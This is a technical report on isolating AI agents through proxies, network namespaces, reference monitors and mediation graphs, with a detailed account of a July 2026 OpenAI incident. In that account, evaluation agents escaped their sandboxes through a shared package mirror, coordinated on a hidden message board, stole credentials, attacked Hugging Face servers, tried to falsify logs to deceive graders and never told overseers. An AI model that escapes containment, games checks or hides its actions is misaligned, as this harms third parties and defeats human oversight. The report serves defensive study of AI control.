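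The next step is to list the destinations the task needs. Ready-made lists save time but allow far more than one project requires. OpenAI's list of common dependencies has 71 domains, including google.com, azure.com and github.com. Docker's *Policies* describes a Balanced preset that permits AI provider APIs, package managers and code hosts. That suits a developer whose agent calls a provider directly, but it allows the direct calls that an inference gateway is supposed to prevent. Docker's Locked Down preset requires the user to allow each destination explicitly.

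The list only works if traffic has to pass through the proxy that enforces it. Most programs will use a proxy if configured to, but a program can ignore the setting. OpenShell therefore places each sandbox in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections that Linux gives to a group of processes. The sandbox's only connection leads to the proxy. Anthropic also uses a separate namespace for Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, and on a Mac the operating system blocks connections that bypass the proxy. NVIDIA's Red Team recommends this kind of enforcement because an operating system can restrict every process in the sandbox, including those that aren't visible to the harness.

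The agent must also be unable to change the rules or work without them. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, commands inside it cannot write to Claude Code's settings files. But Claude can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks, and should if their company relies on the sandbox for oversight.

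Settings that arrive with a project need the same care. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project, so the project's author could run code on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before reading the project's settings.

The proxy should log every connection it refuses. When the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, the page where people review the proposed code. The warning gives the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Most refusals will have ordinary causes, such as a dependency that nobody listed. Repeated attempts to reach several model providers should be investigated.

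Someone then has to decide whether to allow the destination. NVIDIA's Red Team says a person should approve every exception each time, because a saved approval could later let a harmful connection through. But NVIDIA's own OpenShell keeps an approved destination open until someone destroys the sandbox. Claude Code comes closer to the Red Team's advice in its automatic mode, where a classifier can approve a destination for a single command. A narrow permanent rule is better for destinations that agents need every day, because people stop reading prompts they see daily.

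The last step is to repeat the restriction at an independent layer. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Prevent an AI Assistant From Making* (2026) describes two layers in NemoClaw, a product that uses OpenShell. The gateway checks each connection against the rules, and the container is isolated so that traffic can leave only through the gateway. NVIDIA says both layers must fail before an unauthorised connection can succeed.

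That holds for an agent trying to get around the rules, but the second layer doesn't protect against a mistake in them. If an operator accidentally allows a model provider, the gateway will pass the traffic on and the isolation won't block it. A company firewall could catch the mistake if another team maintained the firewall's list separately.

### What each type of rule can distinguish

Operators can write rules based on the destination's address or domain name, the program that opens the connection, or the content of the request. More specific rules can block harmful requests to a service while still allowing useful work there, but they need more maintenance and may require the proxy to read private data.

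| Rule based on | Can distinguish | Broken tasks | Privacy | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | One server from another | Connections fail when a service moves to a new address | No need to read the traffic | High for cloud services, low for fixed internal servers |
| Domain name | One named service from another | Tools that cannot use the proxy fail | The proxy learns which sites an agent visits | Moderate, as projects add services |
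| Calling program | Git from a script the agent wrote | Connections fail when a tool moves or changes | The proxy learns which programs make connections | Moderate, as tools change |
| Request content | A download from an upload, or one project from another | Tools that reject the proxy's certificate fail | The proxy can read everything, including passwords | High, because rules depend on each service's API |

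An address rule works well for an internal database that stays on one server, but badly for large websites, which often share addresses with other sites and change them without notice.

A domain rule is easier to maintain, but it covers everything on the domain. If a rule allows github.com, the agent can reach any stranger's project as well as the company's own. GitHub's firewall also accepts rules for a full web address, which can limit an agent to one path on a site. Claude Code's built-in proxy normally reads only the destination's name, which the connecting program supplies. Anthropic therefore recommends that companies needing stronger assurance use a proxy that decrypts traffic.

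Domain rules that depend on a web proxy can also break legitimate work. Most database software ignores proxy settings, so it cannot connect from Claude Code's sandbox even to a permitted server. If the login test uses a database elsewhere on the developer's Linux machine, the test will fail. The developer could run the test outside the sandbox, but without network or file limits. To keep those limits, the test could start its own database inside the sandbox.

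A rule based on which program opens a connection can let Git reach the code host but block a script that tries to connect directly. OpenShell uses the kernel to identify the program and records a fingerprint of the program's file on first use. If the file changes during the session, OpenShell blocks the connection. Such rules are much weaker for programs that run whatever code they are given. An example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* lets Node.js reach GitHub's API and the npm package registry, and Node.js will run any JavaScript the agent writes.

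Rules about content can protect other safeguards. In another of NVIDIA's examples, an agent can use most of GitHub's API but cannot submit reviews of code changes or change the protections on important branches. An agent with those powers might approve its own work. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, OpenShell's proxy decrypts each request and encrypts it again before sending it on. The operator must protect whatever the proxy stores, and some tools will not work with the proxy unless the operator exempts them from inspection.

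A web request's method does not reliably show whether the request only retrieves information. Codex can limit agents to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods programs normally use for retrieval, but this would stop Git from fetching code over the web, because Git uses a POST request to do so. NVIDIA's sample rules for Git make an exception for this one request. Limiting methods also does not prevent an agent from leaking data in the web addresses it requests.

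### A network policy for the login-test agent

Suppose the company with the failing login test runs its own code repository, inference gateway and package mirror (a server that holds copies of public software packages). The agent needs only these three services.

| Service | Permitted program | Permitted requests | Example of a refused request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Git | Fetch this project and push to the agent's own branch | Push to the main branch |
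| Package mirror | Package manager | Download packages | Publish a package |
| Inference gateway | Harness | Ask an approved model for output | A model call from a test script |

The proxy refuses everything else, including direct connections to model providers.

The repository rule needs a proxy that understands Git, because the branch name is in the data Git sends, not in the web address. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a proxy for the web version of Claude Code. It checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, then attaches the real credential. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) gives a simpler policy for Git on GitHub that checks only the host, port and program, so an agent with the right credentials could push to any project on the site.

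The mirror rule has to block violations as well as record them. NVIDIA's example for the npm registry grants read-only access but omits the setting that enforces it, so OpenShell would log an attempt to publish a package but not block it.

The company might not need a network rule that lets the sandbox reach the gateway. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends only commands into it, nothing inside has to contact a model. Anthropic arranged Cowork this way after finding that the whole product stopped working whenever its virtual machine failed to start. If the harness has to run inside, the rule should name it as the program allowed to reach the gateway. OpenShell's special address for model calls cannot distinguish the harness from other programs in the sandbox.

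When the agent first runs the project's tests, the proxy might refuse two connections. The login test tries to download a browser from an unlisted site, and a test of the customer-question feature tries to call the second provider's model. The company could list both destinations, but allowing the second would reopen the route the policy was written to close. The company could instead install the browser when it builds the sandbox and give the other test saved answers. Both fixes take a developer's time, and similar problems will come up with each new dependency.

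### What lies behind the permitted services

A policy that permits three destinations controls only the connections the agent makes itself. The permitted services have their own connections, any of which can give the agent an indirect path to other systems. To find everything the agent could reach, the company can start with the three services, add every system they can contact, and repeat until nothing new appears. The resulting list is a worst case, because a service may limit what it passes on. For example, a mirror that can contact a public registry may forward only requests for packages, which gives the agent much less freedom than a direct connection.

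A permitted service can also do more than the person who listed it intended. Cowork's rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to somebody else's Anthropic account. The proxy had checked the destination but not the account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the credential issued for that session and blocks the request fields that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

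Anthropic now treats each permitted domain as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available there. It attributes the failure to its custom-built proxy and notes that the widely used isolation software underneath did not fail. That is a good reason to prefer well-tested components, but a well-tested proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through, because the custom proxy followed its rule correctly.

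In the login-test policy, the package mirror probably contacts a public registry whenever it doesn't have a requested package. The company can restrict the mirror to named registries or, more strictly, have staff add approved packages in advance. The mirror also needs prompt security updates, because it can reach outside systems that the agent can't. A package repository was one of the weak points in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

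The code repository may start automated build jobs whenever the agent pushes a change. Those jobs run the agent's code on other machines, often with wider network access and their own credentials. Some may have an API key for a model provider. The company should apply the same network policy to the build machines, or require a person to approve the code before a job runs it. The company also has to control any web search or other tool that the model provider runs behind the inference gateway.

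Tool servers are an especially common exception. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not local tool servers or Claude's built-in tool for fetching web pages. GitHub's firewall does not cover tool servers either. In Cowork, Anthropic moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because inside it they were harder to audit, broke when the machine was updated, and sometimes needed other programs on the user's computer. An agent whose commands can reach only three destinations might therefore have a tool server that can reach the whole internet.

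NVIDIA's Red Team recommends applying the same restrictions to every part of the agent, including its tool servers and any scripts that start automatically. Anthropic similarly suggests running the entire Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine. If a tool server has to stay outside, the company can set a separate policy for it. For example, a server that reads bug reports needs access only to the bug tracker.

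The company cannot set network rules for a tool server that someone else hosts. It can only decide whether to use the server and limit what the agent sends there. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote server can change the server's behavior after a customer has approved it, and advises customers to start with fake data on servers that Anthropic has not reviewed.

### Enforcement in the operating system

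Other research tests whether the operating system can force all of an agent's actions through one checkpoint. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) starts from a failure in the approval controls of agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents. Five of the six frameworks tested let a person approve an action before it runs. In all five, a second action from the same step could take effect while the first was waiting for approval, so rejecting the plan came too late to stop the second action.

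To fix this, Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before a tool carries it out. It holds actions that need approval and refuses those that a person has rejected or cancelled. In live tests, models acted during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with unmodified frameworks and in none of 1,200 runs with SoundGate. Without SoundGate, models probably act during the pause less often in ordinary use than they did in these tests. When Khan tried two models on an independent customer-service benchmark, they mostly made changes one at a time.

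SoundGate can check only the actions that tools submit to it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to it, that tool can act without permission. Khan therefore added two ways for Linux to block network traffic that bypasses SoundGate.

One works at the routing layer. SoundGate and the tool run in a network namespace whose only connection is the loopback interface, which carries traffic only within the machine. The tool can reach SoundGate, but it can't contact an outside server because the namespace has no route to one.

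The other method works in the kernel and does not need a separate namespace. Khan attached four small programs to a control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together. The programs check the destination whenever a process in the group opens a connection or sends a standalone message over IPv4 or IPv6, and they allow only SoundGate's address. Khan prefers this method where the kernel supports it, because it leaves the network layout unchanged.

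Khan reran the tests for all five Python frameworks inside the loopback-only namespace. Each repair still worked, and Linux stopped a tool that nobody had connected to SoundGate from reaching the outside network. In a separate test, the kernel programs blocked all four kinds of traffic they covered. With either method, forgetting to connect a tool causes an error that a developer can notice and fix, rather than letting the tool act unchecked.

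There is less evidence for the network restrictions than for SoundGate itself. The tests in the namespace used scripted plans, so they did not need to contact a model, as a working agent would. A tool sealed inside the namespace also could not send an email, even after SoundGate had approved it. A company using this design would need a trusted service outside the namespace to relay model calls and carry out approved actions, and that service would need its own restrictions.

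SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service tasks, it released all 20 of the agent's changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The tasks took more than 30 seconds. Khan automated every approval, so the test did not measure how long an agent would wait for a person. To keep its decisions after a crash, SoundGate must save each one to disk before answering, which raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

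Neither network method covers effects that stay on the machine. A tool could write to a file that another local program acts on, send that program a message, or share memory with it. Khan tested restricting these channels with seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which kernel functions a process can call. A test tool could use all three channels without the restriction and none of them with it.

That filter blocks all file writing, which would make a coding agent useless. Khan also tested Landlock, a Linux feature that can allow writing in the agent's working folder and block it elsewhere. If a build service with wider network access reads the same folder, the folder becomes a transitive path, and the company has to restrict the build service too.

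Khan's methods work only on Linux and do not protect against flaws in the kernel, a tool that gains higher privileges, or a compromised approver. They also depend on the operator confirming that each restriction is active. OpenShell also uses Landlock, but if the kernel does not support file restrictions, its default is to start the sandbox without them and record a high-severity warning. Operators can set OpenShell not to start without them.

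## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no direct access to the internet. They reached the internet through a package service that OpenAI had set up so that they wouldn't need direct access. The service was a transitive path, because the agents could connect to it and it could connect to the internet. OpenAI staff had seen agents misusing the service more than six weeks before the break-in.

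The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

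### The shared package service

OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox and intended the agents to work separately. Many had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package mirror, an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory software.

Artifactory did not keep its users' activity apart, and agents could write to it as well as read from it, so one agent could leave a note for another. Evidently, no separate network rule limited Artifactory to package sources either, so agents that exploited flaws in the service could use it to reach other internet addresses.

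On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct outbound connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

### Warnings and decisions

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message between agents to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it could not get. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage in July did not know the message board existed.

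On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

That was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. The responders needed a rule requiring them to stop the run. Better detection would not have helped them much, because they had understood what the agents were doing.

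The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. OpenAI brought up a rebuilt copy on July 6, and doing so also erased the messages. The company blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator rights, limited the requests they could make, and stopped giving new research workloads the same shared credential.

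Evaluations resumed on July 7. The rebuilt service still accepted some entries from users without credentials, and agents could still make it contact outside addresses. The first agent got out just after midnight UTC on July 8, and agents had a new message board by that afternoon. The repair had dealt with the stolen administrator rights but had left agents sharing a service that was connected to the internet.

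On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the whole attack and that most of them failed.

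Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19 OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, which Hugging Face had already done. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

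The title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) fairly describes what went wrong between May and July, although the isolation had to fail first. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its public summary changes "could" to "should", which fits the events of June 27 better.

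OpenAI may have responded badly to the early signs because it saw them as a security problem with a server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A team that thinks it has a compromised server will repair it and restart the work, but it would have a reason to keep its agents switched off if it thought they were the attackers.

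### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

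Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Keeping the agents apart would therefore have made a large difference, even if each had been just as willing to cheat.

The agents also never told a person about the misconduct. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

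The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They started with about 285 selected transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the agents' messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied many more, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. The investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to an agent in this larger set.

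OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13 and could redact non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report points out. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

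The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from simple searches of the records. But the figure of 700 attackers and most of the findings about the agents' reasoning depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement about what each agent was doing.

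### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most 213 tasks (198 ÷ 0.93), and at most about 15 of them were among the other 700.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by cheating. The agents did not know the scorer worked this way. Most of them had a correct flag early on, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI was not running.

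OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. It now trains its models to recognise a broken task and ask for help or stop. This training should give agents less reason to look for a way out, but it does not close any of the routes.

Network restrictions can make a task impossible. On May 8 OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory. A company that blocks internet access should therefore check beforehand that the agent can finish its task with the services it is allowed to use.

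### Outside machines, but no sign of outside models

The agents used several computers that OpenAI neither owned nor monitored. The most useful was a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents took control of it on July 9 and used it to run scripts, reach the internet more freely and prepare the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's own platform was not compromised. Agents also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and stored files in somebody else's account at a third company, which OpenAI does not name. In May, agents in a separate training run had set up small relay programs on Hugging Face's hosting service.

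Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that agents ran a language model on any of these machines or copied OpenAI's weights to them. The transcripts indicate that the agents' reasoning took place on OpenAI's servers and that they used the outside machines to carry out commands. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can obtain outside computing, but it is not a case of a model escaping.

The record does not completely rule out that the agents called an outside model. OpenAI says agents used the Modal sandbox to query other companies' APIs with exposed credentials, but it does not name most of those companies. The agents also took dozens of API keys from Hugging Face. METR ran twelve searches of its transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but none was for agents running or calling another model.

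The agents had little need for outside compute, because OpenAI was already supplying them with a highly capable model and their shared board let them pool the computing budgets of separate runs. For example, one agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more of its budget left. The unmonitored compute that mattered most was OpenAI's own. OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents' model calls but ran no chain-of-thought monitor on them.

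### Whether agents altered the logs

OpenAI and METR both found that agents had tried to falsify records of their work, mostly to deceive the test's scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of its transcripts, at least 96 in all. These were small and obvious tests, and METR found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier entry.

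The two accounts conflict if OpenAI meant that its monitors would always see what an agent's commands had really done. They are compatible if OpenAI meant only that agents had not altered its logs afterward, because a log can accurately record the false result that the model received. OpenAI may also have been describing other attempts, since it gives no dates for them. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not comment on the statement.

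METR found that a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning has a good chance of noticing a false entry, because the agents discussed their plans openly and their preparations were visible in the transcripts. Overseers should plan around this finding, since a monitor that sees only commands and results could miss the deception.

OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines, which could provide a second record to compare with the transcripts. This works only while the agent does not control the host. On July 19 agents took over one of OpenAI's host machines and obtained credentials for its security monitoring tool, so the second record must be stored where the host cannot change it.

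### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI first blocked its research sandboxes from using Artifactory and then removed the service from that environment. Its longer-term fixes address five controls that were missing or too weak.

| Missing or weak control | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where Artifactory could connect | Agents reached the internet through it | Separate network restrictions on the sandbox and on the cluster around it |
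| Separation between users of shared services | Agents exchanged messages, tools and credentials | Isolating, restricting or replacing those services |
| Strong isolation of the agents' code | Agents took control of the machines around their sandboxes | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Monitoring of reasoning during evaluations | OpenAI learned of the July activity only on July 19 | Chain-of-thought monitoring of tool-using training and evaluations |
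| A rule for stopping a suspicious run | Staff let the run continue on June 27 | A pause unless staff can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes |

The separate network layers are the most important isolation repair. A virtual machine does not stop an agent that can get out through a permitted service, as the agent did on July 9. With a second set of restrictions on the cluster, an agent that takes over a shared service should still have no route from it to the internet. OpenAI is also trying to prevent a compromised service from changing these restrictions. On July 19, agents with stolen credentials created new connections between OpenAI's cloud systems and the public internet.

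High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service when a workflow requires it. This exception needs close attention because in May agents used an earlier service of this kind, called WebCache, to write files to Hugging Face and set up their relays. A cache is much safer if it can return only pages that somebody has already approved. OpenAI says it will allow live fetching only for workloads that are not high-risk, case by case.

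The monitoring fix does not yet cover every workload in which a model is connected to tools, which is OpenAI's stated goal. In August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations that use tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all other work with tools only for models in its stronger Astra class. A less capable model could still run without a monitor, even though its agents might find a message board that stronger agents had left behind.

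OpenAI also had trouble stopping everything it meant to stop. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down. Six days later, they found another version still running, with little traffic. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt work across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

The repairs led OpenAI to pause training of its newest models, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra. Axios adds that Meta, like Anthropic, has since reported that its models hacked real systems during testing.

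### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". In OpenAI's timeline, the first confirmed leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so for the claim to be true, the monitor would have had to flag something before 04:38 on July 10.

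| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory | July 8, 00:06 | 76.5 |
| Agents start a new message board | July 8, 16:01 | 60.6 |
| Agents run code in a Modal customer's sandbox | July 9, 08:30 | 44.1 |
| An agent finds the 14 Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 | 19.0 |

The timing in OpenAI's claim is believable. The discovery of the credentials would have come too late, but the other three events left plenty of time. The monitor would also have had many chances to flag an agent, because more than 50 were on the main board within a few hours of its first message. If it had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent, independently, the probability of flagging at least one of 50 would have been 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The real probability could be lower, because agents running on the same model tend to reason alike and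 a monitor that misses one may miss the others.

The evidence for the monitor's accuracy is weaker. For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not say how much of that tuning is in the version it now uses every day. As with Anthropic's search of its old transcripts, a fairer test would use incidents the designers had not already seen.

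OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. ExploitGym tasks involve hacking, so a monitor has to pick out the hacking that falls outside the task. If it raised hundreds of false alarms a day across tens of thousands of agents, staff might not have acted on the real one.

Even if the claim is correct, it covers only the breach of Hugging Face's own systems. An alert 24 hours before that breach would have come about 20 hours after agents took over the Modal customer's sandbox, and almost two months after an agent in a training run first used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential, on May 13.

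An alert helps only if somebody then stops the agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the monitor had caught the first connection to the internet on July 8 and staff had met these targets, they would have paused the activity by about 01:06, three days before the breach.

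The same rule would have helped on July 19. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43 agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, and at 15:59 they took over the host machine. Stopping the runs within an hour of the alert would have prevented both.

Had the new rule applied on June 27, the responders would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe, because they knew that the activity was real. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert, but in August it was still working out its full set of severity levels. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert, but this would not have helped on June 27, because staff responded and chose to let the run continue.

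## Can every route from an agent to a model be controlled?

In September 2026 OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Few people think of DNS as a route to a model. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) lists the episode among the year's incidents. The published record of the July break-in, by contrast, doesn't show an agent calling an outside model.

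A company can close that route by letting sandboxes look up only the names they need. It is harder to know about such a route beforehand, or to be sure no others remain.

### What the 1970s papers asked for

Computer scientists defined this problem in the early 1970s, when programs belonging to different people had begun to share one machine. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter the monitor, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

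*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of these requirements. The model can ignore such a rule, later text can override it, and nobody can test how the model will interpret it in every situation.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, turned the first requirement into a general principle called complete mediation, under which the system checks every access to every object. To do this, the system must reliably identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. An inference gateway that issues hour-long tokens reuses an earlier check in this way.

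Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill for the program's use, and the program could encode data in the amount. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which another program could detect. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, because it passes information through something not designed to carry information.

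Lampson also saw that confinement has to be transitive. If a confined program can call a second program, somebody must either trust the second program or confine it too. OpenAI did neither with the package service that its agents used to reach the internet.

### The routes as a graph

A company can draw its systems as a graph. Each program, service or machine is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the first can send the second a request. Some nodes are checkpoints, which check and log every request that passes through them. Mediation is complete if every path from the agent to any model goes through a checkpoint. To test this, the company deletes the checkpoints from the graph and looks at what the agent can still reach:

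mediation is complete ⇔ with the checkpoints deleted, the agent can reach no model

The login-test agent's network policy allows three services: the inference gateway, the package mirror and the code repository. The graph has six nodes, which are the agent, these three services, the approved model and a second provider's model. Arrows run from the agent to each service and from the gateway to the approved model. The mirror has no outgoing arrows because staff load its packages by hand, and the repository has none either. With the gateway deleted, the agent can reach only the mirror and the repository, so mediation is complete.

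Suppose whoever drew the graph forgot the build server, which runs automated jobs whenever someone pushes code. It has internet access because some builds need it. The graph is therefore missing an arrow from the repository to the build server and another from the build server to the second provider's model.

| Step of the search, gateway deleted | Six nodes | With the build server |
|---|---|---|
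| 1 | Mirror, repository | Mirror, repository |
| 2 | Nothing new | Build server |
| 3 | Search has ended | Second provider's model |

The agent now has an unchecked path to a model, even though nobody changed its permissions and every rule in its network policy still works. The company can either remove the last arrow or make the build server send its model calls through the gateway.

A computer can run this search over thousands of services almost instantly, so the hard part is drawing the graph correctly. Six nodes allow 30 possible arrows (6 × 5) and seven allow 42, so adding a seventh service creates 12 more connections that somebody could get wrong. The graph for a company with 1,000 services has 999,000 possible arrows.

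The graph also has to include any open-weight model inside the sandbox, and other agents. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes three agents running in separate sandboxes built with gVisor, software that adds a layer between a program and the operating system's kernel. Three local models share a fourth sandbox, and the agents communicate through a chat server in a fifth. Each agent has different capabilities, but if only one may search the web, the others can ask it to search for them. The sandboxes still protect the host machine, but anyone working out what an agent can reach should treat the three as one agent unless something checks their messages.

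Arrows show which services an agent can reach but not what it may do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent whose permission specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends that each permission name the person, action, resource and conditions. It also recommends that permissions only narrow as one agent or service hands work to another. Under that rule, a build job that the login-test agent started could not call any model that the agent may not call.

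### One closed sandbox

An operator can make the graph of a single sandbox small enough to check. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) puts the whole agent inside a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, with a reference monitor at its edge. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as the same few kinds of file and network operation, so a developer cannot leave a tool unchecked by forgetting to connect it.

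The monitor releases an operation, refuses it, or holds it while the agent carries on with a provisional result. Another model or a person then decides what to do with the held operation. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's tasks, KAIROS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without the monitor. When the monitor instead refused everything its written policy did not cover, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. An operator who wants control this strict therefore has to write a policy that anticipates much of the agent's legitimate work.

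KAIROS guarantees that no effect leaves the sandbox without passing the monitor, however the agent behaves. The guarantee depends on three assumptions.

Operators may wrongly believe that they monitor every channel an agent can use. In the cybersecurity tests that led to its 2026 incidents, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's account, which Willison quotes, Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Testing the connection from inside the sandbox before each run would reveal this kind of mistake.

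**Hempel and colleagues treat the model provider as inside the sandbox.** They have to, because the agent cannot work without its model, and frontier models run on the provider's machines. Anything the provider does with a request, such as a web search, therefore happens outside the monitor's reach. The operator can avoid this assumption by running a model inside the sandbox, but only if its weights are available. Willison's sandbox servers, released in November, avoid it as Cowork does, by keeping the agent outside the sandbox and running only the agent's code inside.

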